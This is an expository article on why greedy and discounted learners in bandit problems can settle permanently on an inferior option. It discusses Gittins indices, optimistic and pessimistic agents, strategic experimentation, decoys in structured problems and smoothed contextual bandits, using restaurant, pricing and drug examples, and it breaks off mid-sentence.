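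Now suppose the old restaurant pleases nine diners in ten. The resident with γ = 0.9 compares 0.87 with 0.9 and never tries the new place, although it has a 0.4 probability of being better. She hasn't made a mistake, because a trial would lower her expected reward by 0.5 at that dinner and raise it by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 at each later one. The later dinners have a combined weight of 9, so the total gain is only 0.36.

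### Rothschild's seller

Economists reached this conclusion by studying how shops set prices. Suppose a seller doesn't know the demand for a product and can offer each customer one of two prices. Each price is an option whose mean reward is the profit on a sale times the chance of a sale. Offering one price shows only how customers respond to that price. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, asked whether a seller who discounts the future and follows the best possible strategy will eventually learn which price is better. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarise the result: the seller may never learn this when choosing from a finite set of prices. Two identical shops with different luck among their early customers could therefore charge different prices forever, even though both sellers behave optimally.

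Even an optimal learner has a positive probability of trying the best option only finitely often. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended this finding to discounted bandit problems in general. "Endogenous" means that the learner's own choices determine which data arrives. According to their description, quoted in the survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), the result generalises Rothschild's finding for two options with 0-or-1 outcomes. It also generalises a 1992 theorem by Banks and Sundaram that allowed other kinds of outcome but required priors with finitely many possible values.

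A learner who follows the Gittins index can abandon an option permanently. While the learner uses other options, the neglected option's record doesn't change, so its index stays the same, unlike the bonus in UCB1, which grows. If the option now in use keeps a higher index, the learner never goes back.

Suppose the old restaurant is again known to please half its diners, and the new one's mean is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A resident with γ = 0.9 tries the new restaurant and has two bad dinners in a row. Her posterior average for it is now 1/4, so her chance of a good dinner would be 0.25 lower on a third visit than at the old restaurant. Even if that visit revealed the new restaurant's exact mean, the information would raise her expected chance of a good dinner by only about 0.016 on each later night, or 0.14 in total after discounting. She goes back to the old restaurant,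 and because she learns nothing about the new one there, she never tries it again.

The table repeats this calculation for other discount factors. The last column gives the chance of such a start when the new restaurant pleases six diners in ten, which makes it the better one.

| Discount factor γ | Dinners expected | Bad dinners at the start that are enough to make her give up | Chance of this if the true mean is 0.6 |
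|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4 | 0.026 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 7 | 0.0016 |

The probabilities in the last column are minimums, because the resident can also give up after a mixture of good and bad dinners. More patience makes the error rarer, but at any discount factor below 1, a long enough run of bad dinners will make the resident stop learning.

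Farias and Gutin prove that, for any fixed discount factor, the Gittins rule has linear regret on some problems. Once the posterior averages are far enough apart, the rule picks the option with the higher average, and with positive probability this happens before the better option has been tried enough.

The general result, which *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy* calls the Incomplete Learning Theorem, is about strategies that are optimal for a discounted total. The paper summarises it as saying that no policy is guaranteed to find the best option, which is too strong, because UCB1 does find it. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* lists it as a myth that the Gittins rule leads to incomplete learning, because Frank Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted version of the rule learns completely.

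A learner can also become more patient over time. Farias and Gutin let the discount factor γ rise roughly like 1 − 1/t, so that at step t the learner plans about t steps ahead. When γ rises in jumps on such a schedule, expected regret under the prior over T steps grows only like the fourth power of log T. They also prove that an approximate index with γ = 1 − 1/t reaches the Lai–Robbins lower bound on regret for 0-or-1 outcomes.

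### What myopia adds to discounting

Myopia, the extreme case of discounting, makes the error more common. In the last example, a greedy diner who chooses the new restaurant when the two look equally good abandons it as soon as bad dinners outnumber good ones. The optimal diner with γ = 0.9, who in effect looks about ten dinners ahead, waits until bad dinners outnumber good ones by two. If the new restaurant's true mean is 0.6, the greedy diner eventually gives up on it with probability 2/3 and the optimal diner with probability 4/9, so looking ahead prevents only a third of the errors.

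Mersereau and colleagues prove a related result for a problem in which one option has a known reward and the rewards of all the others depend on a single unknown number. Choosing the known option gives a learner no new information, so the learner keeps choosing it. If the uncertainty is normally distributed and the known option is best for some values of the unknown number, both the greedy policy and the optimal discounted policy have a positive probability of settling on the known option when another is better. The two policies also have a positive probability of disagreeing forever.

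A greedy crowd also differs from an optimal discounter in who bears the loss. The resident who gives up too early has weighed her own later dinners against what she expects to lose by trying the new restaurant again. Visitors who each come once impose the loss on strangers, whose dinners they did not consider. Suppose again that the new restaurant pleases everyone with probability 0.4, and that a town council values later visitors' dinners with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. If a dinner at the old restaurant is worth 0.5, the council values the greedy outcome at 5, and a single trial of the new one would raise this to 6.7. If a dinner at the old restaurant is worth 0.9, a trial would lower the value from 9 to 8.86. The greedy crowd stays with the old restaurant in both cases, but falls short of the council's discounted optimum only in the first.

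Unlike a passing visitor, a firm that sets its own prices benefits from its own experiments. Yet Harrison and colleagues report that companies with analytical pricing commonly estimate demand with Bayesian methods and then charge the price that looks best, ignoring that they will repeat the process. Their analysis shows that learning can then stop too early and leave profits low. For such a firm, greedy choice is a reasoning error, though a fairly subtle one, because each estimate and each price is correct on its own.

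### Is it a failure if the optimum accepts it?

An optimal discounter can settle on the wrong option, and whether to call that a "failure" depends partly on academic convention. Banihashem and colleagues note that economists more often study the discounted Bayesian optimum, while machine learning researchers study how undiscounted regret grows. Economists call the outcome "incomplete learning", a term that doesn't imply that anyone did badly.

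There is a good case for the milder term. Even the best learner has some regret, and a resident who kept trying options until she was certain would be worse off by her own standard. She can be right not to look for something better even when she knows it may exist.

However, her standard gives almost no weight to dinners far in the future. With γ = 0.9, everything after the hundredth dinner counts for less than 0.003% of the total. This is reasonable if the discount factor represents the chance that the restaurants will close, because those dinners will probably never happen. If it represents only impatience, the dinners will still happen, and she will lose a little at each one. When different people eat the later dinners, it is hard to see why their dinners should count for less just because they arrived later. If everyone's dinners count equally, the total loss grows without limit.

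A crowd of greedy visitors is harder to defend than the patient resident. In the original example, with the old restaurant at 0.5, trying the new one is worthwhile at any discount factor above 1/3, but the crowd never tries it. It seems fair to call this a failure even if one accepts discounting, although no individual visitor chose badly.

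## How much optimism, randomness or repeated use would prevent it?

Few people take an average rating at face value. Some assume a restaurant with few reviews is better than its rating suggests, others avoid it because it has few reviews, and many care more about last week's reviews than last year's. These habits sometimes lead a diner to choose the restaurant with the lower average, so they might prevent a learning failure without anyone intending it.

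Banihashem and colleagues cover many of these habits with one definition. Suppose an option has n outcomes on record. An agent is η-confident (η is the Greek letter eta) if it chooses the option that it values most, and its valuation of each option lies somewhere in the interval

sample average ± √(η/n)

The interval never extends below 0 or above 1, since a mean reward must lie in that range. It contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2η), which is 0.73 for η = 1 and 0.96 for η = 2. With η = 1, an agent may value a restaurant with 15 good reviews out of 25 anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. With 1,500 good reviews out of 2,500, the range shrinks to 0.58–0.62.

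A greedy agent has η = 0. An optimist always uses the top of the interval, and a pessimist always uses the bottom. These can also represent agents who like or dislike risk. An agent with recency bias might use the top if the latest reviews are better than the earlier ones. The definition also allows loyalty to one restaurant and some random choice, such as tossing a coin whenever the two intervals overlap. But when the intervals don't overlap, the agent must choose the restaurant with the higher interval.

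UCB1 also fits the definition, as an optimistic algorithm whose η grows over time, equalling 2 ln t at step t. Banihashem and colleagues are interested in people, whose optimism presumably doesn't depend on how many others will come after them, so they keep η constant as the number of agents T grows.

### Moderate optimism makes failure rarer

If all agents are η-confident, the probability that none of them ever tries the better option is at least of the order

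√((1 + η)/N0) · exp(−O(η + N0Δ²))

When the gap Δ is below the order of 1/√N0, the exponential factor simplifies to exp(−O(η)). The proof again considers the case where the better option starts poorly and the worse one performs steadily. It sets the thresholds for the two options far enough apart that an agent still picks the worse one, even when as optimistic as possible about the better option and as pessimistic as possible about the worse.

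The chance that optimists fail can be calculated in a small case. An optimist's valuation of a restaurant depends only on that restaurant's own reviews, so visitors again end up at the restaurant whose valuation has the higher minimum. Suppose the restaurants please six and five diners in ten, each starts with one review, and visitors have η = 1. The better restaurant's first five reviews are all bad with probability 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, and visitors then value it at 0 + √(1/5) = 0.447. As the worse restaurant gets more reviews, its optimism bonus shrinks and its valuation settles near 0.5, probably without ever falling to 0.447, in which case nobody returns to the better restaurant.

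Including other poor runs, the probability of failure is about 0.02, compared with 0.36 for greedy visitors. With η = 2, it is just under 0.001, because even nine bad reviews in a row are barely enough to cause failure.

Moderate optimism prevents most failures in this example, but the remaining chance of failure doesn't shrink as more visitors arrive. A neglected restaurant's bonus stays at √(η/n), and the better restaurant stays neglected if its average is below its true value by more than that bonus plus the gap. For small gaps, the probability of such a shortfall is of order exp(−O(η)) whatever n is. Any fixed η therefore leaves a fixed chance of failure, and regret grows linearly. To reduce that chance to about 1/T, η has to grow in proportion to log T.

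Banihashem and colleagues also prove an upper bound on regret when everyone is an optimist with the same η. It is of the order

T · exp(−Ω(η)) · Δ(1 + log(1/Δ)) + η/Δ

The first term covers groups that settle on the wrong option, and the second covers the choices that optimists waste on the worse option while learning that it is worse. More optimism shrinks the first term exponentially but increases the second only linearly. If η is a large enough constant times log T, the total is of order (log T)/Δ, which matches the best algorithms. The upper bound also shows that the lower bound has the right exponential form, although the constants in the two exponents can differ.

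It would be strange for a person to be as optimistic as UCB1. At the millionth visit, UCB1 adds 0.53 to the average of a restaurant with 100 reviews. If only 40 of those reviews are good, the visitor has to value the restaurant at 0.93 instead of 0.40.

The lower bound is much less informative about how often failure happens. It applies only when N0 is at least 64η/c² + 1/c, where both means lie between c and 1 − c. For η = 1, the two restaurants would each need about 400 initial reviews. A separate theorem covers smaller N0, but the failure probability it guarantees is roughly c raised to the power of 800, or 1 in 10³²⁰. This is enough to prove that regret is linear, but the true probability with one initial review each is about 0.02.

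### Pessimists and a few optimists

Pessimism doesn't help, because it penalises options with few reviews the most. Suppose the better restaurant is stuck at three good reviews out of ten, while the worse one has five out of ten. A pessimist with η = 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from both averages, so the worse restaurant still leads by 0.2. Once the worse restaurant has 50 good reviews out of 100, the pessimist subtracts only 0.03 from its average, and its lead grows to 0.27.

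Banihashem and colleagues prove that if every agent is pessimistic, to any degree, the lower bound on the probability of failure is the same as for greedy agents, without the factor that shrinks as η grows. The result requires enough initial samples for the most pessimistic agent, because with very few reviews an extreme pessimist would value both restaurants at 0 and choose between them at random, and so explore by accident.

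A few optimists can help a mixed group a lot. Suppose all agents are η_max-confident, and each is independently an optimist with probability at least q, with a level of optimism between η and η_max. Then the upper bound on regret is the same as before, except that the second term becomes η_max/(qΔ).

The proof shows that optimists choose the worse option at most 64·η_max/Δ² times, unless the outcomes are unusually misleading. After about twice that many optimists have arrived, the better option must have many reviews. The confidence intervals are then narrow enough that even a pessimist rates the better option higher, unless the worse one still has few reviews. If only a share q of visitors are optimists, reaching that number of optimists takes about 1/q times as long.

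With a gap of 0.1, η_max = 1 and one optimist in twenty visitors, the proof's upper bound on the number of visitors needed for this is about 256,000. Its constants are crude, so a real crowd would probably need far fewer.

The first term of the bound doesn't depend on the share q, so moderate optimists leave a fixed chance of failure whether they are a few people or everyone. A few optimists can keep regret to order log T only if they are extremely optimistic. Banihashem and colleagues note that optimism is a well-documented bias, which makes it plausible that some people are optimists, but they don't claim that it is typical.

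### Choosing at random

A visitor who picks a restaurant at random one time in ten, whatever the reviews say, isn't η-confident. The ε-greedy algorithm behaves similarly, choosing a random option with probability ε and otherwise the option with the highest average. With two options, each gets at least εT/2 trials in expectation over T rounds, so both averages approach their true values and the group eventually finds the better option.

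However, the random trials never stop. Half of them go to the worse option, so even after the group has found the better one, the expected loss per visitor remains

εΔ/2

With ε = 0.1 and a gap of 0.1, the loss from random choice is 0.005. Greedy visitors who start with one review of each restaurant lose about 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.036 on average in the long run, and optimists with η = 1 lose about 0.002. The greedy and optimistic losses are concentrated in unlucky towns, while random choice spreads its loss over every town.

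A smaller ε reduces the lasting loss but delays the discovery. If one visitor in a thousand chooses at random, a neglected restaurant gets a new review once every 2,000 visits on average. Correcting its average rating takes on the order of 1/Δ² = 100 reviews, or about 200,000 visits. A designer can instead lower ε over time. If the t-th visitor explores with a probability proportional to 1/t, the number of random choices over T visits grows only like log T. But the right constant of proportionality depends on the gap Δ, which nobody knows in advance.

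Real crowds probably contain some randomness of this kind. People get lost, find their first choice full, or follow a friend who hasn't read any reviews. If this happens at a steady rate, the failure theorem for η-confident agents doesn't apply, and the crowd will eventually correct its mistake, but both restaurants may have closed by then.

### Visitors who stay several nights

A tourist who stays for a week has a selfish reason to try an uncertain restaurant on the first night. Each tourist might explore only a little, but over many tourists this could add up. In their 2026 paper on exploration episodes, Banihashem and colleagues show that it needn't be enough. Each agent makes m decisions in a row, with m at least 2, and follows the plan that is best for its own m decisions given everything that earlier agents observed. The main result rests on these assumptions:

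- There are two uncertain options with outcomes of 0 or 1. Their means come from independent Beta priors that every agent knows, and one option has a higher prior average.
- An agent can skip a decision, which yields 0.
- Each decision that the agent doesn't skip has a small selection cost, which represents time and effort.
- The agent's utility is a score based on its m outcomes, minus these costs.

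The score can be the sum of the outcomes, their maximum (one good outcome is enough) or their minimum (one bad outcome spoils everything). More generally, it can be any function that ignores the order of the outcomes, never falls when an outcome improves, and isn't constant.

For every fixed m and a small enough selection cost, there is a positive probability that the option with the lower prior average is better by some fixed margin, yet all agents together try it only a limited number of times. Regret averaged over the prior is therefore linear. When the score is the maximum or the minimum, or when m = 2 and the score is order-independent, this failure has positive probability even if the selection cost is high.

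These agents do sometimes choose the option that looks worse. In one of the paper's examples, an agent makes two decisions and needs both outcomes to be good. Option 1 has a prior average of 2/11 and option 2 only 1/6. But one good outcome would raise the average of option 2 to 2/7, and that of option 1 only to 1/4. The chance of two good outcomes is therefore 1/6 × 2/7 = 1/21 with option 2 and 2/11 × 1/4 = 1/22 with option 1, so the agent starts with option 2. (The paper misprints the first product as 1/22.)

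To prove failure, we therefore have to consider how an option would look after m − 1 more good outcomes in a row, not just compare current averages. If option 2 would still look worse than option 1 does now, no agent starts with it, because even the best results the agent could see in time would not justify the choice.

Suppose tourists stay five nights and initially consider every probability of a good dinner at the new restaurant equally likely. After five bad dinners there, its posterior average is 1/7. Four good dinners would raise it only to 5/11, so if the rival's average stays above that, nobody starts with the new restaurant again. Each later tourist also has five nights and sees the same record for the new restaurant, so they make the same choice.

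Banihashem and colleagues complete the proof by multiplying the probabilities of two independent events. The first is that option 1's posterior average never falls much below its prior average. This has probability at least a quarter of the difference between the two options' prior averages. The second is that option 2 is excellent but starts with a run of bad outcomes. The required run gets longer as m grows, so the guaranteed probability falls exponentially with m. How the actual probability depends on m is an open question.

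The actual probability can be much higher than this argument suggests. Suppose everyone knows that the old restaurant pleases half its diners, and each tourist stays five nights and wants as many good dinners as possible. The first tourist tries the new restaurant. If that dinner is bad, the tourist does best to spend the remaining four nights at the old one, and every later tourist does best to spend all five nights there. If the new restaurant pleases eight diners in ten, the probability that tourists permanently abandon it after the first dinner is 0.2.

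For m = 2, the paper extends the result to scores that depend on the order of the two outcomes. One such score counts only the second outcome, so the first dinner is a trial that affects the score only through its small selection cost. Even then, tourists can stop trying the better restaurant, because a trial is useless if no result would change where they eat the next night.

### When repeated use does help

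Repeated use can prevent failure in some cases. Banihashem and colleagues give an example in which two options have unknown but fixed payoffs, each agent makes two decisions, and only the larger payoff counts. The first agent tries both options, since this guarantees the larger payoff, and everyone then knows both payoffs. This works because one trial reveals an option's payoff and a bad second outcome doesn't reduce what the agent receives.

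The assumption that agents can skip matters for a similar reason. Suppose a tourist wants one memorable dinner and has it on the first night. If she has to eat out again, she no longer cares where, and may pick either restaurant at random. Someone who needs every dinner to be good is equally indifferent after the first bad one. If such agents must choose and they break ties at random, they explore at no loss to themselves, and the group learns which option is better. If they can skip, and skipping saves them even a little effort, they stay at home and the group doesn't get the information it needs.

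Banihashem and colleagues consider exploration without any incentive unrealistic. That seems right for someone prompting an AI system who already has the picture she wanted, but less so for tourists choosing a restaurant, since they have to eat somewhere anyway.

### Neighbours who watch each other

Agents eventually leave in all these models, but economists have also studied long-lived agents who face the same uncertain option at the same time and see each other's results. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, found two opposing effects. Each agent prefers to free-ride by letting the others experiment. But an agent may also experiment more now so that the others experiment later and it can learn from their results. Economists call this the encouragement effect.

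Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) analysed a simpler version in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. In one of their examples, health authorities choose between an established drug, with a known payoff s per unit of time, and a new drug that is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. The new drug never works if it is bad, but if it is good, successes arrive at random at rate λ, with an average payoff g greater than s. The first success anywhere proves that the new drug is good. Until then, everyone's belief p that it is good falls while anyone uses it.

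A greedy authority stops using the new drug when p falls to s/g. A planner who maximises the discounted payoffs of N authorities continues for longer, until the belief falls to

p\*(N) = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs)

where μ is the discount rate divided by λ. With N = 1, this is also the best stopping point for a single patient authority. As N grows the planner stops later, because one success benefits more people.

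Self-interested authorities don't do this. In Keller and colleagues' model, there is only one symmetric equilibrium in which each authority's choice depends only on the current belief. In that equilibrium, experimentation stops at p\*(1), however many authorities there are. Ten authorities who watch each other therefore experiment no more in total than one would alone. They also slow down before they reach p\*(1), each using both drugs while it waits for the others' results.

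The stopping belief determines how often the group abandons a good drug. A group that starts at belief p₀ and stops at belief p abandons a good drug with probability Ω(p₀)/Ω(p), where Ω(p) = (1 − p)/p is the odds against the drug being good. The table shows this probability for a starting belief of 0.6, an established drug worth half as much as a good new one, and a discount rate equal to λ.

| Who decides | Belief at which experimentation stops | Chance of abandoning a good drug |
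|---|---|---|
| Greedy authorities | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| One patient authority, or any number in the symmetric equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A planner for 2 authorities | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| A planner for 10 authorities | 0.08 | 0.06 |

This version has no encouragement effect. An authority can draw the others back to the new drug only by having a success, and after a success it has nothing more to learn from them.

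Taking turns helps somewhat. Keller and colleagues construct equilibria in which authorities alternate between experimenting and free-riding. If they swap roles finitely often, they still stop at p\*(1), because whoever runs the last experiment has no reason to go further than it would alone. If they swap infinitely often within a finite time, they can get close to the planner's stopping point, though more slowly than the planner would. This is more a mathematical curiosity than a practical remedy, since real drug trials take time and only finitely many swaps are possible.

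Authorities could also react to each other's past behaviour, for example by stopping their own experiments after someone free-rides. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) shows that conclusions about free-riding can depend heavily on whether the model allows such reactions. In the drug example, though, these reactions remove only the delay. *Bandits in the lab* (2021) reports that even in the equilibrium with the highest total welfare, players stop experimenting at the same cutoff as a single agent.

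### Can long-lived agents fail to learn?

Keller and colleagues say that agents in the discounted models sometimes give up the risky option even though it is good, and that this happens even under the planner's optimal strategy. Banihashem and colleagues wrote in their 2026 paper that learning failures cannot happen in this literature, essentially because each agent alone can eventually learn which option is best, but this is wrong for the discounted models.

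A long-lived agent could keep experimenting until it knew the answer, but if it discounts the future it chooses to stop, like the patient resident who gives up on a restaurant. The remark is close to true for very patient agents, because as the discount rate falls to zero, so do p\*(1) and the chance of abandoning a good drug. With a discount rate of λ/100 instead of the table's λ, a single authority would abandon a good drug with probability 0.007 instead of 0.33.

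The remark holds in the model without discounting in *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2019), but for a different reason. The players also receive free background information about the risky option, which Keller and Rady compare to the guides and online recommendations that diners can consult about a new restaurant. However weak this information is, the players eventually learn the truth from it, even if nobody ever tries the risky option. The players still free-ride on each other and on the background information, so they try the risky option less than would be best for the group.

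## When does greedy choice find the best option anyway?

Greedy choice can recover from an unlucky start if people keep learning about an option while they avoid it. They can learn about it from background information or from the outcomes of other options. Suppose everyone knows that the mean rewards of the two restaurants add up to 1.1. Visitors stuck at the worse one see its average settle at 0.5, work out that the other's mean must be 0.6, and switch without anyone having to explore.

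Connections between real options are usually looser than this. A shop that sells well at one price will probably sell nearly as well at a slightly higher one, but nobody knows exactly how well. Slivkins and colleagues describe any such connection by a list of possible reward functions, each of which gives a mean reward for every option. The true function is on the list, but nobody knows which one it is. A greedy agent uses least squares to find the function that best fits all past outcomes, then picks the option with the highest mean reward under that function. If the list contains every conceivable function, the options are unrelated and the agent just compares their sample averages.

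### Decoys and self-identifiable problems

A decoy is a false function on the list under which an inferior option is best and has its true average reward. Suppose one restaurant pleases six diners in ten, a second pleases five in ten, and visitors can't infer one restaurant's mean from the other's. Then the function that gives the first a mean of 0.3 and the second a mean of 0.5 is a decoy. Visitors who believe it go to the second restaurant, which is worse, and enjoy half their dinners there, as they expected. If everyone knows that the two means add up to 1.1, this function is not on the list, because its means add up to 0.8.

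A problem is self-identifiable if knowing the mean reward of any inferior option is enough to show that it is inferior. The restaurants whose means add up to 1.1 are an example. In another, everyone in town knows that the best restaurant pleases exactly eight diners in ten, but not which restaurant it is. If they learn that a restaurant pleases only five in ten, they know it isn't the best.

A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. If you can't tell from the mean of some inferior option that it is inferior, then some function on the list agrees with that mean and makes the option best, so it is a decoy. Conversely, if there is a decoy, the mean of its best option fits both the decoy and the true function, so you can't tell from that mean which is right.

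The main theorem of Slivkins and colleagues is that this property determines whether greedy choice works. The theorem assumes a finite number K of options, a finite list of functions and normally distributed noise in the outcomes. Let Γ be the smallest nonzero difference between a given function and any other function on the list, at any single option.

- If the problem is self-identifiable, greedy regret after t rounds is at most the number of initial samples plus (K/Γ)² · O(log t), where Γ belongs to the true function. This holds for any initial data.
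- If there is a decoy and each option starts with one sample, greedy agents choose the decoy's best option in every round with probability at least exp(−O(K/Γ²)), where Γ belongs to the decoy. Regret is then linear.

To prove the first part, suppose people have chosen an inferior option many times. The average of its outcomes is very close to its true mean. Any function that gives this option a different mean is wrong by at least Γ, and with so many outcomes its total squared error exceeds that of the true function. The best-fitting function therefore gives the option its true mean. Because the problem is self-identifiable, the option is not the best one under that function, so a greedy agent doesn't pick it.

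The second part again relies on two independent events, each with a positive probability. The first is that the initial samples of all the other options land near the values that the decoy gives them. The second is that the running average of the decoy's best option stays near its true mean forever. If both happen, the decoy always fits the data best, so the agents choose only the decoy's best option.

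Many other algorithms would also succeed where this theorem says greedy choice does, so its success is little evidence that it is a good way to choose. Slivkins and colleagues prove that in a self-identifiable problem, regret is sublinear for any algorithm that follows one mild rule: it must stop choosing an option once the data show, with high confidence, the option's expected reward and that this makes it inferior. The algorithm can otherwise choose in any way.

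The theorem draws only a coarse distinction between linear and sublinear regret. With two options and Γ = 0.1, it guarantees a failure probability of at least exp(−O(200)), which could be far too small to matter, while its regret bound for the successful case is of order 400 · log t. A version for infinite lists replaces Γ with a margin that the analyst chooses, but it leaves some borderline problems undecided.

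### A pricing example

Suppose a seller can set any price p, and average daily demand is 10 − p. Revenue is p(10 − p), which is highest at a price of 5, where the seller sells 5 units and earns 25. The seller knows that demand falls in a straight line but doesn't know the line, and estimates from early sales that it is 12 − 1.5p. Under this estimate the best price is 4, and the seller expects to sell 12 − 6 = 6 units. True demand at that price is also 10 − 4 = 6, so the seller earns 24 a day, as predicted, and never finds the error.

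Very little bad luck can create this belief. The true average sales at prices of 3 and 5 are 7 and 5. If the seller tried those prices first and observed averages of 7.5 and 4.5, they would fit the line 12 − 1.5p.

The same problem can arise at prices other than 4. For any price p₀ between 0 and 10, a demand line with slope −(10 − p₀)/p₀ that passes through the true sales at p₀ makes p₀ look best. Every wrong price in this range therefore has a decoy, and a seller who settles there loses (p₀ − 5)² a day. Knowing more about demand limits the loss. If the seller is sure that raising the price by 1 reduces sales by between 0.8 and 1.25, the prices where the seller can settle lie between 4.44 and 5.56, and the loss is at most 0.31 a day.

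Considering more than one possibility doesn't necessarily help. Harrison and colleagues analyse a seller who knows that demand follows one of two curves. Suppose these are 10 − p and 18 − 3p, and the seller correctly gives the first a probability of 3/4. Expected demand is then 12 − 1.5p, so a greedy seller again charges 4. Both curves predict sales of 6 at that price, so no sales figure can change the probabilities. If the first curve is the true one, the seller stays 75% sure of it forever and keeps charging 4, although 5 would earn more.

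A seller who refits a demand line every evening may never learn the true slope, even though daily variation in sales keeps changing the price slightly. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) reports that pricing research has proved that greedy prices converge, with positive probability, to an "uninformative price" like the one in the example. The remedies in this literature deviate from the greedy price just enough to keep the past prices sufficiently varied.

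Slivkins and colleagues trace such negative results to Lai and Robbins (1982), who studied a control problem in which someone repeatedly refits a model and acts on it. Keskin and Zeevi (2018) extended that work, while Harrison and colleagues (2012) and den Boer and Zwart (2014) studied pricing with linear demand. Before the general theorem, these were the main proofs that greedy choice can fail when options are related, and each covered one kind of structure.

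### When one number is unknown

The seller does much better with only one unknown. Suppose the seller knows that 10 people would take the product for free, but not how fast demand falls with price. A seller who believes demand is 10 − 1.25p charges 4 and expects to sell 5 units. Actual sales average 6, so the seller notices the error. Any positive price would reveal the true slope.

Mersereau and colleagues prove that both greedy agents and patient optimal ones eventually settle on the best option when every option's mean reward depends on the same unknown number, Z. The mean reward of option i is ηᵢ + uᵢZ, where everyone knows ηᵢ and uᵢ. If no uᵢ is zero, each outcome X of option i gives an unbiased estimate of Z, namely (X − ηᵢ)/uᵢ, and the average of these estimates approaches Z whatever people choose. Greedy choice can still fail if an option has a known reward (uᵢ = 0), as in the trap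 described earlier.

For any fixed value of Z, greedy regret stays bounded. Lai and Robbins proved that regret must grow logarithmically when options are unrelated, but here an agent can confirm that an option is best without going back to the others. Averaged over a prior for Z with a bounded density, regret grows at most like log T. After t rounds, the estimate of Z is off by about 1/√t. An agent picks the wrong option only if Z lies within about that distance of a point where two options are equally good. This has probability of order 1/√t, and the mistake loses only about 1/√t. The expected loss in round t is therefore of order 1/t, and these losses add up to about log T. The bound doesn't depend on the number of options.

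### Most familiar structures have decoys

When a problem has several unknowns, knowing the mean of one option gives only one equation, so decoys are possible. Slivkins and colleagues round the structures that bandit researchers study most to finite lists, and find that almost all problems in each structure have decoys.

In a linear problem, each option has numerical features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Suppose a dinner has two features, each coded +1 or −1, with true weights of 0.6 and 0.2. The best dinner has both features at +1 and a mean reward of 0.8. A dinner with features +1 and −1 has a mean reward of 0.4. Someone who believes the weights are 0.2 and −0.2 would think this second dinner is the best available and would also expect 0.4 from it. That belief is a decoy because it favors a worse dinner but correctly predicts that dinner's mean reward.

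A Lipschitz problem assumes only that similar options have similar rewards: the means of two options differ by at most the distance between them. For any inferior option a with a positive mean f(a), a decoy puts the peak at a and lets the mean fall off as fast as the assumption allows:

decoy(b) = max{0, f(a) − distance(a, b)}

(The paper misprints the maximum as a minimum.) Trying one option thus limits how good its neighbours can be, but never rules out that it is the best.

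When the mean reward is a polynomial function of a number such as a price, the proof shifts a copy of the true reward curve one grid step sideways and lowers it until its peak lies on the true curve. In the quadratic case, this works even if everyone knows how sharply the curve bends.

"Almost all" here excludes functions too close to the edge of the permitted range. It also gives little information about the size of the loss. If a quadratic curve has a leading coefficient of −1 and the grid step is 0.01, the decoy in the proof loses only 0.0001 per choice. Larger sideways steps give decoys that lose more, but the theorem doesn't establish how often greedy agents would end up at each.

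### How varied users replace exploration

The pricing trap disappears if conditions vary in a known way. Suppose the seller knows that demand is 2 units higher in summer at every price. A seller who believes the false line 12 − 1.5p for winter will use 14 − 1.5p for summer, set a price of 4.67 and expect to sell 7 units. Actual summer sales at that price average 7.33. Every false line gives a wrong prediction at its own best price in at least one season, so the problem becomes self-identifiable even though the seller never experiments.

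Bandit researchers call information like the season a context, which the agent sees before choosing. It is often information about the current user, such as a patient's medical record or a reader's browsing history. Slivkins and colleagues extend their theorem to contexts, where a decoy has to match the truth about whichever option it recommends in each context, so fewer decoys are possible when contexts vary.

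The best-studied case is again linear. Suppose a booking site chooses which hotels to show each user, and the same unknown weights determine how much features such as price and distance matter for every hotel. If each hotel's features vary in every direction, independently of the other hotels' features, the problem is self-identifiable, because the site can learn all the weights even from the outcomes of an inferior policy. But if only one hotel has a pool and the site wrongly estimates that users dislike pools, it may never show that hotel and so never correct the estimate.

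How much variation is enough? Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, let an opponent pick the features in every round and then add a little normal noise, with standard deviation σ, to each one. With shared weights and d features, greedy regret is at most of the order

√(T · d) / σ²

up to logarithmic factors, without any initial data. The noise makes the chosen options vary in every direction, so the agent keeps measuring every weight, even if the opponent would have liked to hide one.

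The guarantee weakens quickly as the variation shrinks. Ignoring d and the logarithms, the bound says nothing until T exceeds 1/σ⁴, because regret can't be much more than T anyway. That is 10,000 users for σ = 0.1 and 100 million for σ = 0.01. (Slivkins and colleagues write that such guarantees get worse as σ increases, which is the wrong way round.)

Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, compare greedy choice with every other algorithm on the same problem. Their greedy algorithm updates its estimates only after each batch of Y users, where Y is of order 1/ρ² up to logarithmic factors and ρ is the size of the noise. If another algorithm has regret R(T), averaged over the prior, greedy regret is at most about Y · R(T/Y). If R(T) is √T, this bound is √(Y · T), which becomes about ten times as large when the noise is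 a tenth as large.

The proof shows that one batch of greedy data is enough to imitate one round of any other algorithm. Suppose the other algorithm would have tried an option whose features lie halfway between those of two options the greedy algorithm has chosen. The average of those two outcomes, plus some artificial noise, has the same distribution as the missing outcome. After t users, the greedy algorithm therefore has at least as much information as the other would have after t/Y users, and it uses that information as well as possible for the current user. The problem can still be hard, since Raghavan and colleagues also construct examples with this kind of noise in which every algorithm has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

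### When each option has its own weights

Shared weights help a great deal, because a user's choice of one hotel provides information about all of them. In other applications, each option has its own weights. The effects of two drugs may depend on a patient's age in unrelated ways, so treating patients with one drug reveals nothing about the other. Variation then also has to keep people choosing both drugs.

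Bastani and colleagues give a condition under which this happens. If X is the vector of a patient's features, they require that for every vector u

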